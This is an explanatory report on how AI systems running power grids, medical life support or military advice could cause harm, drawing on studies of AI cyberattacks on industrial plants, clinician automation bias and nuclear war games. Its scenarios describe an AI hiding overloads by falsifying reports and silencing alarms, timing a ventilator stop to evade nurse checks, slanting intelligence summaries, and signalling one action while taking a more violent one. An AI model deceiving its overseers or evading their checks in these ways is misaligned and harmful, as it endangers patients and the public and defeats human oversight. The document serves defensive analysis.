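Grid companies use AI mostly to give advice and to forecast how much electricity people will use and how much the wind and sun will provide. The US Energy Department also uses it to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). A person or an older program still has to act on the results. A wrong forecast could leave too few power stations ready for the evening, but operators would notice within hours, when demand didn't match the forecast.

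Software already controls some grid equipment directly. A program called automatic generation control raises and lowers the output of power stations throughout the day to match demand. It follows fixed rules and cannot plan or give a false reason for its actions, so we can learn little from its record about how an AI agent would behave in its place.

No major grid is publicly known to be run by an AI agent. The IEEE Computer Society, an engineers' association, says industry is moving slowly from dashboards that only display data to autonomous control, and most companies are still near the beginning. Governments are preparing for the later stages. Breaking Agent's *CISA and allies publish secure AI-in-OT guidance for agentic control loops* reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from six allied countries have issued joint advice on using AI, including agents, in systems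 that control physical processes.

### When the AI also reports on the grid

A power company might supply two million people through 300 substations and use an AI agent to switch lines and adjust generators. The same AI might also write the summary that the operators read. If several lines were overloaded on a hot afternoon, the AI could leave them overloaded, silence the alarms and report a normal day.

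At first nobody loses power, so no customers complain, and the operators' screens look normal. The AI can't alter the reading on a frequency meter plugged into a wall socket, but that reading would hardly help, because the frequency of a very large grid barely changes when a few lines fail. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's frequency charts kept working but were of little use to its operators. Neighbouring companies have better evidence, since they measure the power on the lines they share with the affected grid. When they ring the control room, the operators have to decide whether to believe them or the screens.

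Then an overloaded line sags into a tree. Its relay disconnects it without a command from the AI, and as the power shifts to other lines, their relays do the same. This saves the lines from serious damage but can spread the blackout. In the 2003 blackout, many relays disconnected lines that were only overloaded, because during a collapse the current and voltage can look the same as in a short circuit. Automatic load shedding, which FirstEnergy did not have in 2003, might save part of the region by cutting off the rest.

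Once the power goes out, the AI can no longer hide that something is wrong, although it could still send crews to the wrong place. The company's best move is to cut the AI off from the equipment, because otherwise it could reopen any breaker that a crew had closed. The speed of recovery then depends on how many crews the company has. If ten crews each need an hour per substation, including the drive, they can switch 30 substations back on in three hours, but 300 would take 30 hours.

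A wider collapse takes longer to reverse because most power stations need electricity from outside to start. Engineers begin with the few that can start alone, such as hydroelectric dams, and use them to start others. They reconnect customers in small blocks, because too large a block would pull the frequency down and make the restored part of the grid collapse again. Restoring power can therefore take days, even if the grid failed in minutes. Meanwhile, the batteries at mobile phone masts run out within hours, and hospitals and water companies need deliveries of fuel for their generators.

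A blackout of several weeks would probably require physical damage at many sites. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and a replacement can take a year or more. Power companies keep some spares and can often route power around a broken transformer, so losing one or two would rarely leave a city without power for long. To destroy many, the AI would have to get past the relays that disconnect equipment before it burns. Many modern relays are small computers whose settings engineers can change over a network. If the AI can change these settings too, the relays no longer provide independent protection. Power companies can prevent this by allowing changes to the settings only in person at the substation.

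The AI in this example is hostile, but a reckless one could cause a similar blackout. If its developer had rewarded it for keeping interruptions rare, it might delay load shedding in case the overload passed, much as the smoke-detector software learned to avoid false alarms. In 2003, cutting off some customers could have prevented the wider collapse, but it was too late once the fourth line disconnected. An AI that waited too long to cut off one suburb could black out the whole region.

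### Why breaking in is harder

An outsider has to enter the company's network, find a way from the office computers to the control system, and learn what the equipment does without being noticed. In Ukraine this may have taken six months or more. SANS and E-ISAC concluded that the attackers' greatest strength was this long study of their targets and the coordination it made possible. Opening the breakers was easier, and they used the companies' own control software to do it. An AI already running the grid would have that software, the network diagrams and permission to give commands. The Maroochy Shire attacker had a similar advantage because he already knew the sewage system.

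The hardest thing for an outsider to learn may be how the plant works. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues this, and also reports that a group with suspected links to Iran has been reaching industrial controllers at American water and energy sites without needing to exploit any software flaw. An attacker who reaches a controller can operate it, but still needs to know which pump it runs and what will happen if that pump stops.

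AI is making that knowledge easier to get. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes October tests by the security company Frenos, which gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a given goal. Across 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan, three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded only 18% to 32% of the time. Among models that anyone can download, the best foreign one reached 36% and the best American one 5%. Frenos did not name the models, so it is hard to tell whether the weaker ones lacked the skill or refused the task. Its researchers think better supporting software would have raised the scores.

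Frenos tested only planning, but another October test involved real machinery. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes how the consulting firm Booz Allen gave AI models access to an isolated laboratory full of industrial equipment. The models achieved every objective in eight scenarios, and they found other routes when something blocked them. Starting from a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes, compared with months in Ukraine. However, a laboratory is smaller than a utility and has no operators working to keep the power on. Both firms sell security services, so they have a commercial interest in alarming results.

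In a third experiment, which went less smoothly, researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an existing attack from one model of industrial controller to another. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, the AI-assisted work eventually left the device unusable. A hacker who wanted to control the machinery quietly would have failed, but the result might have been enough for one who only wanted to break something. *CritBench* (2026), a collection of 81 tasks set in digital substations, likewise puts most tasks about finding and collecting information in the easier levels and those about changing the physical process in the harder ones.

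The obstacles are likely to keep shrinking. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on simulated attacks, including one on an industrial control system. Each time the researchers multiplied the computing power a model could use, its performance rose by a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off.

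Hackers are already using AI against utilities. In August 2026 the NSA, the FBI and other US agencies warned of AI-generated attack scripts aimed at a common type of Siemens controller (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) describes a wave of attacks on American water systems that changed the water pressure in some towns and led officials to issue boil-water notices. Around the same time, Iranian-backed hackers reportedly forced a British power station to shut down for four days, without affecting the country's wider supply. AI reduced the time and expertise the attackers needed, but the harm so far has been small.

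Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, expect much worse. They argue that governments will build AI agents to attack one another's electricity, fuel and water, and could then lose control of them. Unlike a runaway tank, which eventually needs fuel, a software agent can copy itself and continue. None of this requires superintelligence. In 2025, Dubber and Lazar thought AI agents were least capable of carrying out the final attack without human help, but the Booz Allen result suggests that agents have improved at this. Each new target would still take some work, because a copied agent would lack knowledge of that particular plant. The argument is more convincing for many local blackouts than for one that covers a continent.

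### What limits the damage

No single company runs the North American grid. In 2004 it had nearly 3,500 utility organisations and three separate networks with only a few small links between them. The 2003 blackout affected about a tenth of the eastern network's demand and did not spread to the other two. Disturbances weaken with distance, and the strongest lines absorbed much of this one. Most of New England disconnected from the collapsing area and kept its power.

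Separate ownership protects people less than these figures suggest. The trouble at one company in Ohio still spread to seven other states and Ontario, because the companies' grids are connected. If hundreds of utilities also bought control agents built on the same model, a neighbouring utility that should warn of a problem might be relying on a copy of the same AI, with the same flaws or hidden aim.

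The rule that a grid should survive the loss of any one part also gives less protection against a hostile controller, which could disconnect the two most important lines in the same hour. It could choose when to act, as the Germanwings co-pilot did.

Manual operation and restart plans are the best protection against a long blackout, provided that they work without the AI. A company that has replaced most of its field staff may have nobody to send to operate its switches by hand, and a restart plan is useless if the only copy is on the system that has failed. CISA advises companies to prepare for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". It was writing about human hackers, but a company with an AI in its control room could rehearse for the same situation by disconnecting the AI for a day, running the grid from separate instruments and timing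 how long its crews take to reach each substation.

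## What could an AI running life support do?

An AI that controlled a ventilator could kill the patient within minutes, far faster than a blackout harms most people. A nurse could prevent the death with a hand-operated pump, but only if the nurse found out in time, and the AI might also control the alarm.

### Machines that adjust treatment by themselves

Some medical machines already change a patient's treatment without human approval. These closed-loop devices have a sensor that measures the patient, a program that compares the reading with a target, and a pump or valve that delivers the treatment. If the sensor in an automatic insulin system detects rising blood sugar, the program makes the pump deliver more insulin, and the next reading shows whether it was enough. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop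 Control Technology* (2023) gives other examples, such as ventilators that adjust oxygen to the level in the patient's blood and anaesthesia machines that adjust the drug to the patient's brain activity.

American regulators approved the first insulin system of this kind in 2016. In 2022 they approved software that adjusts anaesthetic gas during surgery to keep the amount the patient exhales at a level the anaesthetist chooses. European hospitals have had ventilators that adjust most of their own settings for more than a decade. All of these systems are designed to meet narrow targets within set limits. No regulator is publicly known to have approved a general-purpose AI agent to run a ventilator or an anaesthetic.

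A closed-loop device can hide a patient's decline even when it works exactly as designed. For example, as a patient's lungs fail, a ventilator can keep their blood oxygen at 95% by raising the oxygen in their air supply from 30% to 50%, then to 80%. The blood oxygen alarm stays silent because the reading is normal. Once the supply reaches 100%, the ventilator can do no more, and the staff discover a crisis that began hours earlier. The FDA therefore recommends that devices show how much treatment they are delivering as well as the result.

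### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine, is the classic case of misplaced trust in medical software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of them died of their injuries.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which had to be between the beam and the patient. Earlier models had hardware interlocks to stop the strong beam from firing without the target in place. The Therac-25's designers removed many of the hardware interlocks and left safety almost entirely to the software, according to Computing Cases' *System Safety*.

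In 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within seconds. The software mishandled the quick correction, and the strong beam hit the patient directly. The screen showed that the dose had been too low, so the operator pressed the key to continue and the machine fired again. The treatment room had a camera and an intercom, but neither was working that day.

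The manufacturer was slow to suspect its software. *The Therac-25 Incidents* notes that the first safety analysis left out the software, and that the investigation looked only at the hardware when problems began. The eventual repairs included a separate circuit that measured the radiation and shut off the beam after one pulse if the level was unsafe. Leveson and Turner point out that such a circuit protects against a wide range of faults, even if engineers haven't found every software error.

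The same circuit would stop a hostile AI if the AI could not disable it. Many newer machines may not meet that condition. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson reports that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls those backups.

### A ventilator and its alarm

An AI running a ventilator could stop the machine. A patient who cannot breathe on their own would suffer brain damage after about five minutes without air.

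In one hospital, the alarm has its own sensor in the breathing tube, its own battery and no connection to the AI. It sounds 20 seconds after the air stops. A nurse reaches the bed 40 seconds later and needs another minute to disconnect the ventilator and start pumping air by hand. By then the patient has gone two minutes without air, which leaves a margin of three minutes.

In another hospital, the AI also runs the alarm and draws the breathing trace on the nurses' screen. When it stops the ventilator, the alarm stays silent and the trace looks normal. A nurse checks on the patient every 15 minutes and still needs a minute to start pumping. Brain damage begins after about five minutes, so the nurse has to arrive within the first four and see at once that the patient's chest isn't moving. If the ventilator stopped at a random moment, the chance of a nurse arriving in time would be four in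 15, or about 27%. But an AI that knew the schedule could stop the ventilator just after a check, and the nurse would then arrive about ten minutes after the brain damage had begun.

The AI could harm a patient without stopping the ventilator. Breathing tubes sometimes come loose by accident, and the AI would only have to silence the alarm when one did. Most models did something similar in the server-room test, when they cancelled the rescue alert. A second alarm would add little protection if it took its reading from the ventilator's own sensor or if the AI had permission to mute it.

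A slower attack would give staff more time to intervene but would be harder to recognise. If the AI gave slightly too much sedative for several days, the patient's decline could look like the illness. An AI that also wrote the patient's notes could falsify them to make the death look natural, as the doctor Harold Shipman did for patients he murdered. No alarm would sound, so the patient's safety would depend on a doctor questioning the dose.

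### Do doctors catch a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the doctors with unaltered advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

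That trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping the other doctors. Studies that compared clinicians' performance after wrong advice with their unaided performance found somewhat smaller effects. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice lowered performance on a professional dermatology task from 51.0% to 43.9%. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss.

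Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*) gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Working alone, the doctors chose a treatment that experts rated as optimal 47.1% of the time. Those who saw a single AI recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, though the difference could be due to chance. Following every recommendation would have scored only 31.8%. The doctors often improved a poor recommendation by changing the dose slightly. But they also chose the AI's exact plan about 19 percentage points more often than unaided doctors did, with no clear difference between good and poor advice.

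Doctors are also good at stopping gross errors. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care doctors worked in a mock ward with a mannequin, a nurse played by a researcher and an AI that sometimes suggested dangerous doses. The doctors stopped 83% of the dangerous doses, or 92% counting the times they asked for senior help. The nurse's attempts to change their minds worked only 5% of the time. But the dangerous doses were extreme and the doctors were under no time pressure. They also stopped 29% of the safe doses, so some of their success came from general caution. A deceptive AI would probably suggest a dose that was only slightly wrong and give a plausible reason for it.

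Wrong advice can be much more convincing when sources seem to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them change their minds. Overall, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, but an AI trying to mislead a doctor could choose sources that seemed to support its wrong answer.

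It could also earn trust before doing harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, the most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly and the least experienced 79.7%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 45.5% and 19.8%. A real product would rarely be wrong that often, but a patient, deceptive AI might try to build trust in a similar way.

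Some simple measures help clinicians avoid relying too much on an AI. They defer to it less if they form their own opinion before seeing its suggestion, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning label in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors ChatGPT advice that was wrong in half the cases. The group that also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on tests and a traffic light based on three other models' ratings of each answer scored 7.6 points higher. The traffic light would help less if the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

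In all of these experiments, a doctor received advice and then had to decide what to do. A closed-loop device acts unless somebody intervenes, so the doctor must first notice that a decision is needed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research from aviation and similar fields in which people overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag. The evidence for intensive care is thin. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a single qualitative study, which suggests that clinicians may become less able to notice and correct a system's errors as automation increases. The trials may therefore overestimate how well staff would supervise a machine that treats patients by itself.

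### From one patient to thousands of hospitals

A hospital can cope with one broken ventilator, but it has too few staff and spares to cope if they all fail together. In an intensive care unit with ten patients on ventilators and six staff on duty, if one machine stops, somebody can pump air by hand while a colleague fetches a spare. If all ten stop, the six staff can each keep one patient alive, which leaves four patients without help. If one AI ran the ventilators in 2,000 such hospitals and stopped them all at once, 8,000 patients would be without help, and no hospital could borrow staff or machines from its neighbours.

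Copies of the AI in different hospitals could act at the same time without communicating, because they would share any flaw or hidden aim and could each check a clock. Ordinary software has already failed on this scale by accident. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, and hospitals had to postpone operations.

Medical devices may also start to receive updates more often. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) discusses guidance that lets manufacturers get advance approval for a plan for future changes to an AI-enabled device. Manufacturers can then improve devices faster, but one bad change could affect many patients. Trying each update in a few hospitals first would expose flaws that show up quickly, but not an AI that waited until the update was in wide use before causing harm.

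Small harms could add up to a large one even without an emergency. Suppose each of the 2,000 hospitals ventilates 400 patients a year and 30% of them die. Each hospital would then have about 120 deaths a year, and that number would typically vary by about nine through chance alone. If the AI raised the death rate to 31%, each hospital would have four more deaths a year, too few for anyone there to notice, but 8,000 more people would die each year across all the hospitals. Health officials could detect the rise by comparing these hospitals with similar ones that did not use the AI, because total deaths would typically vary by only a few hundred through chance. The comparison would be more reliable if officials had chosen at random which hospitals got the AI first.

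### Staff, spares and device rules

Real hospital systems are less uniform than this example. Hospitals buy different makes of ventilator, many machines don't depend on a network, and intensive care staff watch their patients closely. Patients in surgery may be the best protected, because an anaesthetist is present throughout. The American Society of Anesthesiologists told the FDA that operating rooms would be a particularly safe setting for closed-loop anaesthesia (ASA, 2022).

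A person asleep at home with an insulin pump has less protection. An insulin overdose usually takes longer to do serious harm than a stopped ventilator, but the person may sleep through the warning signs, and the sensor that should raise the alarm is often the same one that guides the pump. The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider limits on how much treatment a device can deliver and how fast. Its example is a machine that never supplies gas with less than 21% oxygen, the level in air. Such limits protect against a hostile AI if they are built into a separate part of the device that the AI can't change.

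The FDA also recommends a fallback mode, in which a device that detects a fault stops automatic control and lets a person take over. A hostile AI would not report itself as a fault, so a separate monitor should be able to trigger the fallback. The FDA also warns that staff can lose skills when a machine makes their decisions, which could weaken the hospital's last defense, taking over by hand. Its guidance isn't binding and makes no specific recommendations on machine learning.

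### Air and water far from Earth

According to the National Research Council's *Advanced Technology for Human Support in Space* (1997), life support on a spacecraft means controlling temperature and humidity, renewing the air, recycling water, and managing food and waste. Astronauts on the International Space Station can ask engineers on the ground for help almost immediately. Vera's *From Space to Street* (2025) says that signals to Mars can take 20 minutes each way and that contact may be lost for up to two weeks. A crew there would have to deal with many emergencies alone. Designers of a Mars base must also plan for periods between crews, when nobody would be there to make repairs, according to *Environmental Control and Life Support System (ECLSS) Options for Mars Transit* (2023).

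NASA has wanted automated life support since the 1960s, with little success in space. *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* (Jones, 2019) reports that the space station still used simple, separate controllers for each process. In 2006 NASA dropped a requirement for the station's water system to find and isolate its own faults, because this was too difficult. Automation worked better on the ground, where software ran an experimental water recovery system day and night for 16 months. Jones blames the slow progress in space partly on having only one working system to learn from, compared with about a billion cars.

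The signal delay matters more for failures that become dangerous quickly. Four people in a cabin of 100 cubic metres breathe out about 2.4 cubic metres of carbon dioxide a day. If the equipment that removes it stopped, the level would rise by about 2.4 percentage points a day and reach 4%, which American workplace safety authorities consider immediately dangerous, after about 40 hours. In that time the crew could have 60 exchanges with Earth at 40 minutes each, unless the failure came during a two-week blackout. A fire or a large air leak could kill the crew before Earth received their first message.

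An AI that falsified the carbon dioxide readings could hide the buildup for most of those 40 hours. The crew might get headaches and blame tiredness, and the gas would gradually impair their thinking. A battery-powered meter that the AI couldn't alter would give them back nearly all of that time. They would also need a way to run the equipment by hand, because they can't leave the cabin and nobody can come to help.

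A Mars mission may not need to give an AI that much control. Jones cites a 2003 paper, which Jones co-wrote, arguing that simple, reliable controllers are adequate for life support and that more advanced ones add complexity without clearly making the system more reliable. An AI could still diagnose faults and plan repairs for a crew far from Earth, while simple controllers that it cannot reprogram keep the air breathable.

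## What could an AI with a say over weapons do?

An AI that advised commanders could help start a war without controlling any weapons. It would only have to convince them that an attack was coming, or that their enemy would back down.

### Weapon, adviser and launcher

An autonomous weapon picks its own targets and attacks them. Simple kinds have existed since at least the Second World War, when some torpedoes homed in on sound. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, cite these torpedoes and the automatic guns that dozens of countries use to defend their ships against missiles. Mistakes by such systems can kill people. In March 2003, an American Patriot air defense system near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British jet as an enemy missile. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

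The number of people autonomous weapons can kill depends on their range, their ammunition and how many an army can afford. For this reason, Maas and colleagues doubt that these weapons will soon cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions. They consider the use of AI in or around nuclear weapons a much greater risk.

An AI would find it hard to fire nuclear missiles by itself. In the United States, a launch needs secret codes and at least two officers acting together, so an AI without the codes or a connection to the equipment couldn't fire anything, however good it was at strategy. But these safeguards stop only unauthorised launches. The officers check only that the order is genuine. The president who gives it relies on other people, and increasingly on software, to know whether the country is really under attack.

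An AI adviser with no authority to launch weapons could still contribute to a crisis, because it would sort intelligence, predict the enemy's moves and draft options before humans decide what to do. Suppose 20 reports about a rival's forces arrive overnight, of which 17 are routine and three are alarming. The AI's summary accurately describes the three but leaves out the rest. The general who reads it concludes that the rival is preparing to attack and puts the bombers on alert. The rival sees this and alerts its own forces, so the next night's reports give real cause for alarm.

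The adviser could help cause a war without wanting one. If its developer had penalised it heavily for missing an attack and only lightly for false warnings, it would learn to warn too often. The short time to decide makes false warnings more dangerous. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and much of that time is spent detecting it and reaching the president. A president with ten minutes left is unlikely to ask for the other 17 reports.

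### Payne's nuclear war games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions in words.

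The game also simulated accidents. Whenever a model did something at least as serious as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing that action with something one to three steps more violent. Only that model was told that the change was an accident.

| Model | Actions that matched the signal | Games with tactical nuclear use | Full nuclear war |
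|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 86% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 79% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 64% | Twice, both by accident |

Tactical nuclear weapons are smaller nuclear weapons meant for military targets near the fighting. Payne's figures for their use cover every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards. Two of those actions only threaten a larger attack, so the figures may include a few games in which the model never fired a nuclear weapon.

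Claude was reliable only when little was at stake. It did roughly what it had announced for 84% of its least violent actions, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its most violent ones went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

The evidence that Claude followed a deliberate strategy is weaker than the evidence for the pattern itself. Payne counted an action as a match if it scored within 50 points of the signal, and the milder actions are close together on the scale, so a model that announced it would recall its ambassador and then sent troops on raids across the border would have counted as keeping its word. The nuclear actions are farther apart, and a difference of one step is usually enough to count as a mismatch. Payne also quotes Claude as acknowledging the strategy, but in that passage Claude explains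 why it is going beyond what it expects its opponent to do, and doesn't mention its own signal. Whatever Claude intended, an opponent who trusted its signals would have been least prepared at the nuclear level, where the danger was greatest.

Eight of the 30 available actions were conciliatory, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times (6.9% of choices). After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side reduced its violence only 25% of the time.

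GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war. In one game it chose a final warning, one step below the top of the scale, and in another a series of tactical strikes, three steps below. The accident rule turned both into full nuclear war. That only partly excuses GPT-5.2's choices, because a leader who escalates that far accepts the risk of an accident. Gemini did choose full nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions described an imminent enemy strike.

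The most worrying result for anyone who tests models before using them is how much a deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior. A tester who had tried only games without a deadline would have called it cautious. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

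In one of the deadline games, GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out, and Gemini concluded that it was bluffing. On the last turn, GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of nuclear strikes and chose that action. An adviser that made Gemini's mistake would tell a president to ignore a real threat.

### How far the rules pushed the models

The game rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that made concessions would usually lose territory. The text of one scenario said that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Another mentioned the taboo against nuclear weapons but said that a government facing destruction had to consider every option. No real lives were at stake. The rates of nuclear use are therefore a poor forecast of what the same models would do in a real crisis.

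But the rules didn't force the models to escalate. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns of one scenario and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, while other pairs went much further in the same scenario. The differences between models are probably real, though 21 games are too few to measure them well. The effect of deadlines is also uncertain because, as Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines used different stories from those without.

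### The same question, five times

An AI adviser would more often have to recommend one option from a list than play out a whole war. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested models on this kind of choice with 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They varied the country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the stakes, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

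In 76 of the scenarios, the model had to say how far a country should escalate a crisis. It could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

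The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who wanted support for a nuclear threat could sometimes have got it by asking again.

Some of this inconsistency comes from the test's settings, which add randomness to the models' answers. Less randomness would probably make a model more consistent, but not necessarily safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model on these prompts, recommended no escalation more often than any other model (58% of its answers), but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often (1.9%).

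The advice also depended on the country receiving it. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies. The effect of wording is harder to defend. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at risk and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response raised DeepSeek's rate by eight percentage points, although most models' rates changed little.

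GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, crossed the threshold for nuclear use most of the time in Payne's games but hardly ever recommended using nuclear weapons in the benchmark. The benchmark asks single questions, so the model has no losing position to rescue or deadline to beat, whereas in the games it can have both. Neither study gives an army a fixed measure of the model's aggression to check before buying it.

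### What is missing is people

Neither study had human players. Both cite a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne says the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that they can be. The experiment had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether people would have refused to use nuclear weapons where the models did.

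As a rough comparison, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne warns against relying on this too much, because 80 years is a short time and nobody can observe how people behave in crises that end in nuclear war.

A second gap, which matters more for an AI adviser, is that neither study shows whether a commander would follow the advice. Payne's models were the leaders, with no human staff to object, and the benchmark stopped once the model had answered. The intensive care doctors in the sepsis experiment moved towards the AI's plan whether it was good or poor, and officers under more time pressure might do the same. Researchers could test this by giving experienced officers the same simulated crisis with an honest AI adviser, a slanted one or none, and comparing what they ordered.

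### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

He doubted the alarm because he expected a real American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and the ground radar had detected nothing. Even so, he later said he had been only about 50% sure it was false. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for the radar whatever he told them, so it's uncertain whether he prevented a war. His job, much like an AI adviser's would be, was to tell the people in charge what the sensors had seen.

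Some invented numbers show why the radar was so useful. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is one in 100,000, and the satellites detect 99% of real attacks and give a false alarm one night in a thousand. If the satellite alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is only about 1%, because false alarms are so much more common than attacks. If a separate radar system with the same error rates also reports missiles, the chance rises to about 91%.

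If one AI processes the data from both systems, and a fault in the AI always sets off both alarms together, the second alarm adds no information and the chance of a real attack is still about 1%. An officer who thought the two systems were independent would believe it was 91%.

A deceptive AI could raise a false alarm that is harder to doubt than the one from the Soviet satellites. Petrov was suspicious of that alarm partly because it showed only five missiles. An AI that knew what officers expected would report hundreds, and would make the radar screen show them too.

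Human judgement can also fail when the machine is right. In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Members of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, while the ship's computer system recorded that it was climbing. Putting a person in charge helps only if that person has good evidence and enough time to consider it.

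### Human control in 2026

All the nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. These promises reduce the risk that an AI will launch nuclear weapons itself. They do much less to reduce the risk from an AI adviser, because a president can freely make the final decision based on false information.

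Rules on autonomous weapons are looser. No treaty in force specifically bans them, and Maas and colleagues found in 2023 that most states developing military AI had not agreed to firm limits on its use. A Pentagon directive from that year called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate.

In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, set out an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself. He ordered work on AI agents for managing battles and advising commanders, from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to discover that a model is cautious in one kind of crisis but reckless in another. He also created a board that could waive any requirement not set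 by statute. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth also told officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts, which led to a dispute with Anthropic. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defense, but argued that today's leading AI models are not reliable enough to power them. He said the department had turned down an offer of joint research to improve their reliability.

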